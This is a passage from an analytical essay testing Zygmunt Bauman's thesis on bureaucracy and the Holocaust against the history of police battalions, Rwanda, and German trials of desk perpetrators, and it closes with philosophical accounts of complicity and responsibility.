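The battalion's history also gives little support to the idea that units removed their keenest killers. For smaller shootings, officers asked for volunteers or chose men they knew to be willing. Lieutenant Gnade came to enjoy the killing, and in December 1942 he received an award for his part in the ideological training of the troops. A few others became enthusiastic, while the largest group killed when they had to but did not look for opportunities. Many in this group held their fire when nobody was watching. Bauman thought most people slip into the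 roles society gives them, but the battalion's men behaved differently from one another in the same role.

The battalion shot about 38,000 people in total, according to Military History Matters' *The 'ordinary men' who committed mass murder*. Browning estimated that it forced about 45,000 onto trains to Treblinka. Some of the policemen had guarded the assembly point for deportations of Jews from Hamburg in 1941, before they shot anyone. Within a year, these men had been both far from the killing and near it, though Bauman's theory treats people in those positions as two groups.

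### Killers without an office

Much of the violence in eastern Europe did not depend on German organisations. Palmer and Brzeziński report Joanna Tokarska-Bakir's argument that Bauman largely sidesteps Polish antisemitism and local participation in the genocide, although he briefly mentions a Polish debate about them.

Arad describes what this participation meant for Jews who tried to escape. Tens of thousands hid in the ghettos, tens of thousands fled to the forests, and thousands jumped from the trains. Most of them died. German pursuers shot many, and peasants murdered others for their possessions. The Germans used bribes, threats and appeals to existing antisemitism to encourage people to hand over fugitives, and Battalion 101 used Polish informers to find Jews in the woods.

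In July 1941, residents of the Polish town of Jedwabne forced hundreds of their Jewish neighbours into a barn and burned them alive. The historian Jan Gross made the massacre widely known in *Neighbors*, more than a decade after Bauman's book appeared, and historians still disagree about how far Germans instigated it. Whatever the Germans' part, the killers had lived beside their victims for years and did not need files or a division of labour to stop seeing them as people.

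A peasant who robbed and murdered a fugitive had no superior to obey and no technical standard to meet. Fear of the Germans, greed and hatred are enough to explain what he did. The Trawniki men differ somewhat because they served in a disciplined organisation, which many had joined to escape prisoner-of-war camps where Soviet soldiers were starving to death. But the Germans usually left some of the most direct violence to them.

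Bauman could reply that neighbours and peasants could never have murdered six million people without the German state. That is surely right, but the state also relied on them. A deportation could empty a region of Jews only if those who escaped it found nowhere to hide, and the offices that planned the trains could not control that.

### What the officials knew

The account should work best for officials who never met a victim. Bauman allowed that they might know of the final result, but he wrote that any such knowledge would stay in "the remote recesses of their minds".

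Officials at the highest level knew that the Jews were to be killed. Arad writes that at the Wannsee Conference in January 1942, Heydrich told representatives of the ministries about the plan to exterminate 11 million European Jews. Lower officials could have read the regime's publications. Browning quotes a December 1941 article from a weekly circular for the Order Police, titled "A Goal of This War: Europe Free of Jews", which announced that Germany was now removing the Jews from Europe. He notes that the regime spread the same message among the general public. The article did not mention gas or shooting, but nobody who read it could think that the deportations were an ordinary resettlement.

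Albert Ganzenmüller, the state secretary in the transport ministry, wrote to Himmler's chief of staff in July 1942 that a train with 5,000 Jews was leaving Warsaw for Treblinka every day. Treblinka was a small place on a branch line. Ganzenmüller knew that far more people were going there than it could house, though the letter does not prove that he knew about the gas chambers.

Walter Stier, who scheduled special trains from an office in Kraków, told the film-maker Claude Lanzmann decades later that he had been too busy to leave his desk and that Treblinka had been only a destination to him. Bauman would predict almost exactly this testimony, but a man in Stier's position would say the same thing even if it were false.

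The railway's accounts don't quite match Bauman's example of a manager who thinks only in tonnes per kilometre. Hilberg showed that the railway charged the SS for deportees as passengers, at a reduced group rate. Children under ten travelled at half fare, and those under four went free. The guards had return tickets, but the deportees had one-way tickets. Anyone who prepared these bills had to know that the trains carried families and that nobody had paid for their journey back. The paperwork did not hide the people in the way Bauman supposed, so if the clerks felt nothing, there must have been another reason. Perhaps the familiar form of the bill made its contents seem normal.

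Finance officials had even clearer information. Under a decree of November 1941, German Jews lost their property to the state when they moved their residence abroad, and the state applied the decree to the people it was deporting. Before they left, the deportees had to list what they owned, including household goods and clothing. Finance offices then auctioned the furniture, while city officials found new tenants for the flats. These officials did not need to know how the owners would die, but they could hardly do their work without assuming that the owners would never return.

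Most of these officials probably lacked only the details, and many had little wish to learn them. They are therefore a poor example of moral invisibility if the term implies ignorance.

### Where the account fits

Bauman's account best fits the deportation of Jews from Germany and western Europe and the seizure of their property. Established offices did much of this work with forms and procedures they already had. Each official could finish his part without seeing any violence, and few had to hate Jews to do it. The account also helps explain the ghetto clearings, since policemen who had helped send people to their deaths could say, and perhaps believe, that they had only stood in a cordon.

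Bauman's account explains the mass shootings badly and the hunts for fugitives hardly at all. It describes some of the working methods of the Reich Security Main Office but misjudges the men in charge. These exceptions are large because most of the six million victims came from Poland and the Soviet Union, where the Germans and their helpers carried out much of the persecution in plain sight. Even when victims there were sent to die in a distant gas chamber, armed men had usually broken into their homes first.

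## Has the thesis rightly been called too general?

Bauman's account fits the deportations from western Europe much better than the shootings in the east, yet he drew conclusions from it about modern society as a whole. Many critics think he generalised too far. They and his defenders are often discussing different claims, because his book contains at least three, and an objection to one may not affect the others.

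- The neutralisation claim: modern organisations can neutralise the moral judgement of the people who work in them.
- The necessity claim: the Holocaust could not have happened without such neutralisation.
- The tendency claim: modernity as such tends towards genocide.

The claim that bureaucracy can be used for genocide, or even that a particular genocide depended on it, is much weaker than the claim that bureaucracy tends towards genocide. The Germans could hardly have deported the Jews of Greece to Auschwitz without railways, but nobody concludes from this that railways tend towards genocide.

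### A possibility or a tendency?

Bauman rejected the tendency claim. He warned that people who stopped seeing the Holocaust as a breakdown of civilisation might go to the other extreme and call it the normal product of modernity. He called it "a possibility that modernity contains" and denied that modern bureaucracy "must result in Holocaust-style phenomena". He also objected on moral grounds, because if genocide were simply the truth about modern society, little would distinguish it from the other suffering that such a society causes every day.

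Bauman illustrated the idea with a story from *Le Monde*. A journalist interviewed people who had survived hijackings and found that an unusual number of the couples had divorced. During the hijackings, good husbands had turned out to be selfish and bold businessmen cowardly. The journalist decided that neither the everyday character nor the one seen during the hijacking was the true one, since each man had been capable of both all along. Bauman thought that modern society, in the same way, had always been capable of both its ordinary civilized life and the Holocaust.

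Other passages in the same chapter are hard to reconcile with the story. Bauman wrote that people may fear most that the admirable and murderous faces of modern society, like two sides of a coin, cannot exist without each other. He presented this only as a fear, but he asserted in his own voice that the Holocaust was "a legitimate resident in the house of modernity" and would not be at home in any other. The chapter, *Sociology after the Holocaust* (Bauman 1989), also calls such events "legitimate outcomes of civilizing tendency, and its constant potential". *An Unsolved Problem* (2018), a blog post on the book, quotes his statement in a later chapter that bureaucracy "is intrinsically capable of genocidal action".

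"Capable" and "potential" describe a possibility, but "outcomes of civilizing tendency" goes further. Bauman takes a position between the two when he says the bureaucratic spirit "increased the probability" of choosing solutions like the Holocaust. This is the most reasonable version of the tendency claim, because a condition can make a rare event more likely and still leave it rare.

Sympathetic readers usually take Bauman to claim only that modernity made the Holocaust possible, as Elshtain does in *The Holocaust as an Ongoing Possibility*. Bauman said the same when he defended the book against Kershaw's criticism. But in that response, which Palmer and Brzeziński quote, he also named a link he considered decisive, a modern attitude of "we can do it therefore we will do it". People with that attitude would use their powers because they had them, so the attitude is a motive as much as an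 enabling condition. Critics who attribute to Bauman the claim that modernity tends towards genocide ignore his disclaimers, but they have some basis for it in his own words.

### Bureaucratic states that committed no genocide

One objection, associated with the Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer, is that many states had modern bureaucracies and never committed genocide. Britain, Sweden and the United States all had ministries, files and trained officials in 1939, and none of them built death camps. These examples show that bureaucracy is not enough to produce genocide, but Bauman had already said this.

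It also does not refute his statement about probability. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking still makes the disease more likely. Testing the statement would require comparing how often genocide has occurred in states with modern bureaucracies and in otherwise similar states without them. Bauman made no such comparison. He proposed treating the Holocaust as a sociological "laboratory" that had exposed hidden features of modern society, but a single experiment without a control group can only show that something is possible.

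The history of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, offers a rough comparison. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, as Menschenfreund recounts, and thirty other American states had similar laws by the 1930s. Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Iceland and Finland passed them too. These governments were gardening in Bauman's sense, with scientific advice and competent officials. Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and then murdered some 200,000 patients, but the other states did not go on to murder. The comparison supports Bauman's view that the wish to weed a population was common in modern states. It also suggests that something besides bureaucracy and a gardening ambition decided whether officials moved from sterilising people to killing them.

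The sociologist Natan Sznaider (2016) objects to Bauman's use of the word "modern". Historians once explained Nazism by Germany's *Sonderweg*, or "special path". On this view, Germany, like Italy and Japan, had become a nation and an industrial economy late and in a hurry, before democratic habits could take root. Bauman treated Germany as an example of modernity rather than an exception to it. But Britain and the United States are usually considered the typical modern countries, and Britain was a multinational empire and the United States a nation of immigrants. If the drive for a homogeneous society is the mark of modernity, neither country is typical. Sznaider adds that he found nothing in Bauman's book that seriously challenges the *Sonderweg* thesis.

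One possible answer comes from Palmer and Brzeziński, who say that by modernity Bauman meant a zeal for order, which readers miss if they see only his sociology of offices. On this reading, Britain and Sweden could have modern offices without the grand design that makes such offices dangerous. Bauman's second example was Stalin's Soviet Union, where a regime with a very different ideology killed on a huge scale in pursuit of a planned society. Read this way, the thesis is better, but it is no longer about modernity in the usual sense. If "modern" means "obsessed with order", the claim that the most modern states are the most dangerous is unsurprising.

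### War and dictatorship

If many governments had the offices and several had the ambition, the difference probably lay in politics, which Bauman wrote little about. Palmer and Brzeziński say that the Second World War is largely missing from the book. They agree with the critics Bauer and Larry Ray, a British sociologist, that Bauman neglected the upheaval in which the Holocaust took place. This neglect makes genocide look like a potential of any modern state, when it may belong to a particular kind of state in particular circumstances.

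Bauman's own summary of the twisted road to Auschwitz shows the omission. The scheme to send Jews to Madagascar became thinkable because Germany had defeated France, which owned the island, and it failed partly because Britain still controlled the sea. Bauman also mentions evidence that in July 1941 the Nazi leaders were considering dumping Europe's Jews in Russia, beyond a line from Archangel to Astrakhan. That plan depended on a quick victory, which never came. At each turn the war determined which options the officials had. Yet Bauman concluded that the choice of extermination was "a product of routine bureaucratic procedures". Officials may well have compared the remaining options in a routine way, but routine doesn't explain why so few remained, or why letting the Jews live where they were was not one of them.

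The story of the divorced couples has the same gap. The husbands' selfishness came out only because someone hijacked the aeroplane. The equivalent in German history would be defeat in 1918, the economic collapse after 1929, the destruction of the opposition in 1933 and another war. A theory of what modern societies are capable of also needs to explain such events, and Bauman gave them only a few pages on social dislocation.

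Sznaider thinks Bauman's approach also loses the distinction Arendt and the philosopher Karl Jaspers drew between criminal states and states that commit crimes. A state that commits crimes may still have courts, newspapers and opposition parties that can expose those crimes, whereas in a criminal state the people who would expose them are in prison or in exile.

Bauman recognised this difference when he recommended competing centres of power as a protection against genocide. Palmer and Brzeziński point out that modernity can also produce such pluralism. If so, the tendency claim fails on Bauman's own terms unless he can show that modernity favours the danger over the protection. He came close to denying that it does in an afterword of 2000, where he wrote that the world was no longer one great garden but had split into many small plots. By then he thought that genocides meant to build a new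 order had become unlikely.

### One modernity or several

Hans Joas, a German sociologist, praised the book as "one of the decisive texts of a sociology after Auschwitz", but he, Ray and the British sociologist Ali Rattansi objected that Bauman treats modernity as one thing. Science, industry, constitutional government, nationalism and colonial conquest are all modern, but they can conflict, and it matters which of them contributed to the Holocaust.

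Ray calls the result a "partial and fragmented" critique, assembled from earlier ones. He also finds it curious that Bauman attacks the "myth of the civilising process" without properly engaging with Norbert Elias, the sociologist who used the phrase "civilising process". Elias had argued that people learned to restrain their violence as states monopolised the use of force. Bauman does mention Elias in the introduction, saying that he portrayed recent history as the elimination of violence from daily life. Sznaider thinks Bauman misrepresented Elias as a believer in steady progress towards a world without violence, a position that is much easier to refute.

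Azmi Bishara makes a related objection in Arab Center Washington DC's *Modernity and the Mechanisms of Moral Neutralisation*, arguing that Bauman does not separate civilisation in general from its modern form. Bauman's introduction gives this some support. As the ultimate lesson of the Holocaust, he quotes a passage by Rubenstein in which civilisation means slavery, wars, exploitation and death camps, but also medical hygiene and beautiful art. Slavery is thousands of years older than the modern state. If civilisation has always had two sides, the Holocaust may show only that modern means made an old danger worse, not that modernity created it.

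Rattansi complains that Bauman neglects colonial empires. European governments conquered and killed large numbers of people overseas, often in the name of racial superiority, so this history should be relevant to any link between modern states and mass murder. Palmer and Brzeziński reply that the book does mention colonialism. Bauman wrote that Nazi officials saw occupied Poland as "quasi-colonial" territory, and he returned to the subject in later work. But these few remarks are not a comparison, and a comparison might have helped his argument. Britain and France are less convincing examples of harmless modernity if they were liberal at home but ran murderous empires abroad.

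Bauman's critics can also point to modern ideals that the Nazis hated. Krupa (2012), in *Auschwitz i nowoczesność*, compares Bauman with Jean Améry, a former Auschwitz prisoner who kept a positive view of modernity. Améry's experience gives him no special authority on the causes of the Holocaust, but anyone who condemns the Holocaust by appealing to equal rights uses a standard that modern politics did much to establish.

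These objections weaken the tendency claim most, because any claim about what modernity tends towards has to specify which part of modernity it means. They matter much less for the neutralisation claim, which is about how large organisations divide work and does not depend on a theory of modernity.

### Rwanda in 1994

Between April and July 1994, members of Rwanda's Hutu majority murdered most of the country's Tutsi minority. In *Understanding the Holocaust*, Brecher quotes an estimate of up to 850,000 dead, or about 10,000 a day, which matches the highest one-day toll at Auschwitz. Other estimates of the total are nearer half a million. The killers used machetes and guns, and often knew their victims. If Bauman thought that killing so many people so quickly required industrial methods and distant offices, the Rwandan genocide shows that he was wrong.

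The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons for *The Order of Genocide* (2006). He estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence. Most of the men he met had been ordinary farmers, and most said they had been on good terms with Tutsi neighbours beforehand. They told him they had joined in because they feared the Tutsi-led rebel army, which was at war with the government, and because other Hutu men pressured them. These were prisoners explaining their own crimes, so they had reason to emphasise pressure and play down hatred, as the German defendants did.

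Straus also emphasised the power of the Rwandan state. It had officials at every level down to small groups of households, and it had long required villagers to turn out for unpaid communal labour. Once the advocates of genocide controlled a district, they could use these officials and this habit of obedience to send men out to kill, which organisers called "work".

The Rwandan genocide had a hierarchical division of labour, in which orders passed down through the ranks, but little functional division of labour. Kelman's conditions of authority and routine were present, and so was dehumanising propaganda, but a man who joined a group hunting his neighbours knew what the group was for. The case supports Bauman's view that the authority of a state can draw ordinary people into murder, but it also shows that they need not lose sight of the victim.

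Bauman later tried to fit the killings in Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s into his theory. Palmer and Brzeziński explain that he distinguished "societal" genocides, in which a state murders people who do not fit its design, from "communal" ones, which help bind a community together. He put the Nazi and Stalinist murders in the societal group. In communal genocide, he wrote, the killing is "personal" and happens in broad daylight, and murderers and victims know each other by name. He regarded both kinds as "offshoots of the modern condition".

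This accepts that modern genocide can happen without distance, and it rightly rejects the idea that Africans and Bosnians were acting out ancient tribal hatreds. But it makes the theory very hard to test. If killing by remote officials and killing by next-door neighbours both count as evidence of modernity's danger, it is hard to imagine a twentieth-century genocide that would count against the theory. The two types also overlap more than Bauman allowed. Rwanda's killers had a state directing them, and Palmer and Brzeziński find it curious that Bauman ignored the communal side of the Holocaust, as in the massacre at Jedwabne.

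### Mann's rival explanation

In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann agreed with Bauman that murderous ethnic cleansing is modern, but gave a more specific reason. Democracy means rule by the people, and where "the people" comes to mean one ethnic group, the others become obstacles to self-government. Mann thought the danger was greatest when two ethnic groups claim the same territory and each has a real chance of ruling it. The weaker side may then fight because it expects help from abroad, or the stronger because it believes it can win quickly. Mass killing usually follows only when radicals capture a divided state during a war or similar crisis. He thought that democratising countries were more dangerous than settled democracies, and that leaders seldom intended mass murder from the start.

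Rwanda fits this closely. Its government had legalised opposition parties in 1991, was fighting a rebel army with bases in Uganda, and had signed a power-sharing agreement in 1993. Hutu extremists took control after someone shot down the president's plane in April 1994. Bauman's theory does not explain why the killing began there and then, whereas Mann's explains both the place and the timing fairly well.

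Mann's account fits the Holocaust less well. Jews made up less than one per cent of the German population and claimed no German territory, and Hitler had abolished German democracy eight years before the mass shootings began. To connect the case with ethnic rivalry, Mann has to rely on the Nazis' fantasy that a Jewish enemy stood behind Germany's real ones, above all the Soviet Union. Bauman's idea of a gardening state, which removes people because they do not fit a design, describes the position of German Jews better than a contest for territory does.

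The two theories also explain different things. Mann explains when political conflicts become murderous, and Bauman explains how a state that has started killing gets its clerks to help. They compete only over the tendency claim. (In his introduction, Bauman had even cited Mann's earlier work as a corrective to the belief that civilisation reduces violence.)

Mann has the better case on that claim. He names conditions that come and go, so his theory allows for peaceful modern states. Palmer and Brzeziński defend Bauman's book as an "active dystopia", a warning about what could happen rather than a forecast, and complain that critics who object to its gloom forget the need for vigilance. The warning is fair, but people who want to be vigilant need to know what to look for. Critics have rightly called the tendency claim too general. Its strong form is false, because many modern societies have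 shown no such tendency, and Bauman never gathered the evidence needed to support the weaker claim about probability.

### Whether the Holocaust needed bureaucratic indifference

To support the necessity claim, Bauman argued that technology and organisation set the Holocaust apart from the many massacres, some of them close to genocide, that he granted people had committed without any modern bureaucracy. Brecher instead thinks the Holocaust was unprecedented because the Nazis intended to kill Jews and Roma across a whole continent simply for being Jews and Roma, and he sees parallels elsewhere for its efficiency.

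Both may be partly right, since carrying out an intention to find and kill every Jew from Norway to Greece required officials who could keep registers, draft decrees and schedule trains. An angry crowd could not have done it. But the claim that bureaucracy was necessary is trivially true if "the Holocaust" means the murder exactly as it happened, because its railways, poison gas and even paper forms were then necessary too. The interesting question is whether the Germans could have murdered most of Europe's Jews without a large bureaucracy. In western Europe they almost certainly could not. In the occupied Soviet Union, where they killed well over a million people mainly by shooting, the army's conquests and a supply of willing men mattered more than the division of office work.

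Even where bureaucracy was indispensable to the killing, moral neutralisation may not have been. A registry or a timetable is equally useful to a murderer whether the clerk who draws it up is indifferent, frightened or enthusiastic. Eichmann's department functioned with men who believed in what they were doing.

Bauman's best argument here is that a state could hardly count on finding a desire to kill in "all those thousands of ordinary clerks and professionals" whose help it needed. That is plausible, and it means that many people had to comply for other reasons. But fear, ambition or mild dislike of Jews could also make a clerk comply, and each would leave his moral judgement more or less intact. The evidence therefore supports a more limited claim, that the Nazis could not have carried out the Holocaust across Europe without bureaucratic organisation and the compliance of many people who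 were not fanatics. Nobody has shown that this compliance had to come from bureaucracy's effect on their consciences.

### Whether the Nazi state was a bureaucracy at all

Most of these objections do not address the neutralisation claim. States that have not committed genocide are no evidence against it, because an organisation can have an ability that it never uses for murder. However, two critics question whether Nazi Germany is a good example of a modern bureaucracy.

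Bauer, whom Menschenfreund quotes, says that the German administration was often "a fumbling, ineffective, contradiction-ridden machine", in which rival fiefdoms fought one another. Yet it killed Jews with unusual efficiency, which Bauer attributes to ideology. This is a good objection to Bauman's picture of smooth modern management, but a weaker one to his account of conscience. Officials in a muddled administration can also tell themselves that the decision is someone else's, and rival offices with overlapping powers may even make that easier.

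The organisation theorist Paul du Gay argues in *The Bureaucratic Vocation* (2020) that Bauman misread Weber. Bauman, he says, treats the official as an incomplete person whose missing conscience must be restored. Weber saw impartiality as a moral achievement in itself, one that takes training and self-control and protects citizens from officials' private loyalties and enthusiasms. The Nazis despised this ethic, and du Gay relies on Jane Caplan's history of the German civil service for an account of how they attacked it. When they came to power in the state of Oldenburg in 1932, they froze most appointments and promotions, forced some officials to retire and put party members in their place. After 1933 they did the same across Germany, often against the resistance of civil servants dismayed at the breach of normal procedure. They wanted an official to be like a Germanic vassal, bound to his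 leader for life and death. On this view, the Nazis could do what they did partly because they had broken impartial office, and Bauman blamed the institution they had attacked.

The purges count heavily against one claim in Bauman's book, that the bureaucratic way of working could serve a genocidal aim "without major revision of its structure, mechanisms and behavioral norms". The Nazis evidently thought some major revision was necessary. But they did not replace everyone, and many of the officials who stayed went on impartially applying rules that were themselves criminal. The finance officials who auctioned deportees' furniture did not need an oath of personal loyalty to do it. Impartiality protects people from corrupt or spiteful officials, but not from unjust laws that officials apply correctly.

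The neutralisation claim is thus the best supported of the three, as long as it describes what can happen rather than what always happens. The policemen who remembered only standing in a cordon, and Milgram's participants who only read out the words, are evidence that dividing a task can weaken people's resistance to it. Neither case shows that every office has this effect, and Caplan's dismayed civil servants suggest that respect for procedure sometimes gives officials a reason to resist. The effect probably depends greatly on what happens to officials who object. Weber expected an official to voice his objections before obeying, but after 1933 German officials had seen colleagues lose their posts for less than that.

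## Does distance reduce responsibility, or only the sense of it?

Even if dividing a task weakens people's resistance to it, they may still be fully responsible for the result. Bauman mostly described how officials come to feel unaccountable, and they can be wrong about that. The District Court of Jerusalem had to decide whether distance was an excuse when it tried Eichmann in 1961.

### The Jerusalem judgment

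Eichmann argued that he had only rounded up Jews for deportation and had killed nobody. The judges replied that the responsibility of someone who delivers a victim to his death is "no smaller, and may even be greater" than the killer's (quoted in Time's *Israel Judgment Day*). They reasoned in *Eichmann Judgement* (1961) that, because people at many levels had taken part in the crime, a participant's distance from the actual killer "means nothing" as a measure of his responsibility. In general, they wrote, responsibility increases "as we draw further away from the man who uses the fatal instrument" and reach the higher ranks of command.

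The judges were describing a chain of command, in which the people furthest from the killing usually have the most power over it. They did not mean that distance itself makes people more responsible. For a railway clerk who was as far from the gas chambers as Eichmann but commanded nobody, the judgment implies only that distance is no excuse.

What the distant person knows also matters. The judges held Eichmann responsible for his part in the Final Solution only from the time he acted in full knowledge of it. He said he learned of Hitler's order from Heydrich at the end of the summer of 1941. The judges concluded that he knew earlier, partly because he had been receiving regular reports of the Einsatzgruppen's shootings since the end of June. When they sentenced him, they said that from the time he knew, each train of a thousand people made him an accomplice in a thousand murders. According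 to *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann* (1961), he was "not one iota" less responsible than the person who pushed the victims into the gas chambers.

The judges were stricter about the evidence when they considered 93 children from Lidice, a Czech village the Germans had destroyed. Eichmann's department had ordered officials to hand the children over to the secret police in Łódź. The judges convicted him only of taking part in the deportation, because the prosecution had not proved that the children were murdered, let alone that his department took part.

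Eichmann's main defence was that he had obeyed orders. The Israeli law under which he was tried did not allow that defence, but the judges still considered whether his orders had been "manifestly unlawful", since this could affect his sentence. In *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, they quote and adopt an Israeli military court's description of such an order as one whose illegality should fly above it "like a black flag". An order to exterminate a people clearly meets this test, but an order to find a locomotive for Thursday meets it only if the person who receives it knows what the locomotive will pull. The division of labour can therefore keep a subordinate from knowing the fact that should make him refuse.

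### From the killer to the typist

For decades, West German courts treated most participants in the Holocaust leniently. Bernhart, Tanner and colleagues explain in *300,000 Counts of Aiding and Abetting Murder* (2020) that the courts distinguished a perpetrator from an accessory largely by asking whether he had wanted the crime as his own. Someone who had killed on orders could therefore be considered an accessory. The jurist Jürgen Baumann mocked the result as one offender with sixty million accomplices.

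A technical law of 1968 then reduced the punishment for accessories who did not share the murderer's base motives. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, ruled in 1969 that this also shortened the time limit for prosecuting them, which had therefore run out in 1960. The change especially helped desk perpetrators, whose motives were hard to prove, and it left an official who had felt nothing about his victims safer than one who had hated them. Prosecutors could still charge people who had knowingly helped with killings that were cruel or treacherous in themselves, as the gassings were.

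Prosecutors usually had to connect the defendant with a particular killing. Fritz Bauer, the prosecutor behind the Frankfurt Auschwitz trial of the 1960s, disagreed with this approach. He argued that the camp was a single operation and that anyone who knowingly served in it took part in the whole. West Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected his view in 1969, objecting that it would make a doctor who only treated the guards, or even one who had saved prisoners, guilty of aiding murder.

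De Mildt's *Fußnote zur „Justizwende“ in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2017) describes a 1986 case in which a Krefeld court took an approach close to Bauer's. Wolfgang Otto had run the commandant's clerical office at Buchenwald when the SS shot the communist leader Ernst Thälmann there in 1944. The court inferred from Otto's post that he must have taken part. The BGH overturned the conviction because he might have been away that day, and Otto promptly produced an alibi that nobody could refute.

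De Mildt also shows that the law was only part of the problem. In 1959 the central office for investigating Nazi crimes told a court that prosecutors did not generally intend to charge minor recipients of orders, such as members of shooting squads or cordons. He concludes that the reasons for leaving such people alone were political and never legal.

The approach changed with the Munich trial of John Demjanjuk, a Trawniki man who had guarded Sobibor. No witness could connect him with a particular death, but the court reasoned that the camp existed only to kill, so every guard had helped with the killing. Two later cases extended liability to office workers.

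| Defendant | Work | Accessory to | Sentence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Demjanjuk | Guard at Sobibor | 28,060 murders | Five years (2011) | Died in 2012 before the BGH could rule |
| Oskar Gröning | Counted stolen money and guarded luggage at Auschwitz | 300,000 murders | Four years (2015) | BGH upheld the conviction in 2016; he died in 2018 without serving the sentence |
| Irmgard Furchner | Typist to the commandant of Stutthof | 10,505 murders and five attempted murders | Two years, suspended (2022) | BGH upheld the conviction on 20 August 2024 |

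Gröning sorted the victims' money by currency, recorded it and took it to Berlin. On at least three days in 1944 he also stood on the arrival ramp while trains unloaded Jews from Hungary, and guarded their luggage so that nobody plundered it in front of them. The BGH (2016) readily treated this ramp duty as aiding the murders, because the undisturbed luggage helped to keep people calm on their way to the gas chambers.

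The judges held that even on days when Gröning was not on the ramp, he helped the Nazi leaders, who could order the murder of the Hungarian Jews only because they had a camp full of reliable subordinates. It made no difference that the leaders had never heard of him. Under German law, an accessory's help must advance the crime or make it easier, but the crime need not depend on it. The judges distinguished Gröning from the doctors in the 1969 ruling because his duties were directly connected to the killing. Brüning (2025), in *BGH, Urt. v. 20.8.2024*, notes that the Gröning ruling was the first in many years in which the highest court confirmed the guilt of an SS guard at Auschwitz.

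Furchner was 18 when she began work at Stutthof, near Danzig, in June 1943. She took dictation and typed letters and orders for almost two years. Of the 10,505 victims, 9,500 died from the conditions in the camp, 1,000 were gassed there, and five died at Auschwitz after being sent on from Stutthof. The documents carried no initials, so nobody could prove which of them she had typed. According to the BGH (2024), the trial court concluded that she had handled most of the correspondence and had also supported the commandant simply by being dependable.

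The appeal judges had to consider whether typing was too ordinary to count as aiding murder, since German law often protects people whose normal work happens to help a criminal. The Federal Court of Justice's *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024), a summary in English, explains that Furchner lost this protection because she knew what the men she worked for were doing and sided with them by continuing to help. This reasoning is almost a direct reply to Bauman's account of technical responsibility, because it holds a typist who knows a letter's purpose responsible for more than typing it correctly.

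However, neither Gröning nor Furchner was far from the victims. Furchner could see the prisoners' assembly ground from her office, and the trial court found that she smelled burning bodies every day. German courts have said much less about officials who never went near a camp. Albert Ganzenmüller of the transport ministry went on trial in 1973, but he fell ill and the court never reached a verdict.

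The sentences also suggest that a minor role reduces responsibility. Gröning received four years for helping with 300,000 murders, whereas Eichmann was hanged. (Furchner's sentence was light partly because the court applied juvenile law.) The jurist Claus Roxin argued that someone who controls an organisation with interchangeable members commits the crime through it, even though the subordinate who kills is also guilty. He regarded a person with no such control as an accessory. On this view, a commander is more responsible because of his control, regardless of his distance from the killing.

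### Many hands and shared projects

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the wider difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, because that person may know or control little. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because this blames people who had no part in the decision and lets those who did avoid individual blame.

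Thompson proposed judging each official separately. An official is responsible for an outcome if something he did or failed to do was a cause of it and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He need only be *a* cause, so it is no excuse that someone else would have done the same job. He is also no less responsible because others are responsible too. Robert Nozick had made the same point by saying that responsibility is not like a bucket, which holds less each time someone takes a share.

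But some contributions seem to make no difference. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the firestorm would have killed about as many people if any one crew had not flown. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, no crew was responsible for the deaths.

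Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. In his view, accountability depends on a "participatory intention", the intention to do one's share of something the group is doing together. A participant need not want the result. A bomber's navigator who hates the raid but still plots the course intends to do his part in it.

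Kutz's test also works quite well for the BGH's two doctors. The doctor who saved prisoners was working against the camp's purpose, so he was not taking part in it. The doctor who kept the guards fit for duty is a harder case, because it depends on whether he meant to help the camp run or only to treat the sick. In its 1969 ruling, the BGH treated both as obviously innocent.

Other philosophers think Kutz gives up too much by dropping causation. John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices make a difference to the world through what the main wrongdoer goes on to do. If they did not, it would be hard to see why they should answer for the harm and not merely for their bad intentions. The BGH's rule lies between these views, since it requires that the accomplice actually helped but not that the crime depended on that help.

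### The clerk and the train

Suppose a clerk schedules a train that takes a thousand people to Treblinka, and he knows the SS will kill them there. On Thompson's account, he is responsible for their deaths unless someone forced him, because the timetable was one of the causes and he drew it up knowingly. He is responsible even if a colleague would have scheduled the train had he refused. On Kutz's account, he is responsible because he knowingly did his part in the deportation.

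The two accounts differ if two clerks each draft a timetable and the office uses only one. Thompson's test does not make the clerk whose timetable went unused responsible for the deaths, although he was equally willing to help. Kutz can hold both responsible, since both did their part. Kutz's answer seems right about the clerks' characters, but Thompson's better explains why the relatives of the dead would have a particular complaint against the clerk whose timetable was used.

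Suppose the clerk does not know what the train is for and has no reason to suspect. He has still partly caused the deaths, but on Thompson's account his ignorance excuses him. The result is the same on Kutz's account, because the clerk intended to help run a railway, not to help with a murder. On both theories, then, distance can reduce responsibility by keeping someone from learning what he is part of, but only if his ignorance is real and not his own fault.

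Most real clerks fell between these cases. A man who handled group bookings in which only the guards had return tickets had reason to ask questions, even if nobody had told him about gas. If he didn't ask because he feared the answer, he can't use his ignorance as an excuse, since he chose it. He may be less blameworthy than a clerk who knew everything, but he is not innocent. Bauman remarks that people naturally avoid worrying more than they must, which accurately describes this clerk's psychology but doesn't excuse him.

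When responsibility is free-floating, a clerk may know exactly where the train is going and sincerely believe that only his superiors answer for it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has argued that people are blameless for a wrong they don't recognise as wrong, if they are not to blame for their mistake. Elizabeth Harman replies that failing to care about what matters morally is itself blameworthy, however sincere the person is. If Rosen is right, Bauman's mechanism could sometimes reduce officials' responsibility as well as their sense of it. But the clerk's mistake would have to be blameless, and if he would see at once that he must not push a family into a gas chamber, he already knows most of what he needs to judge his work on the timetable.

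### When a machine takes part

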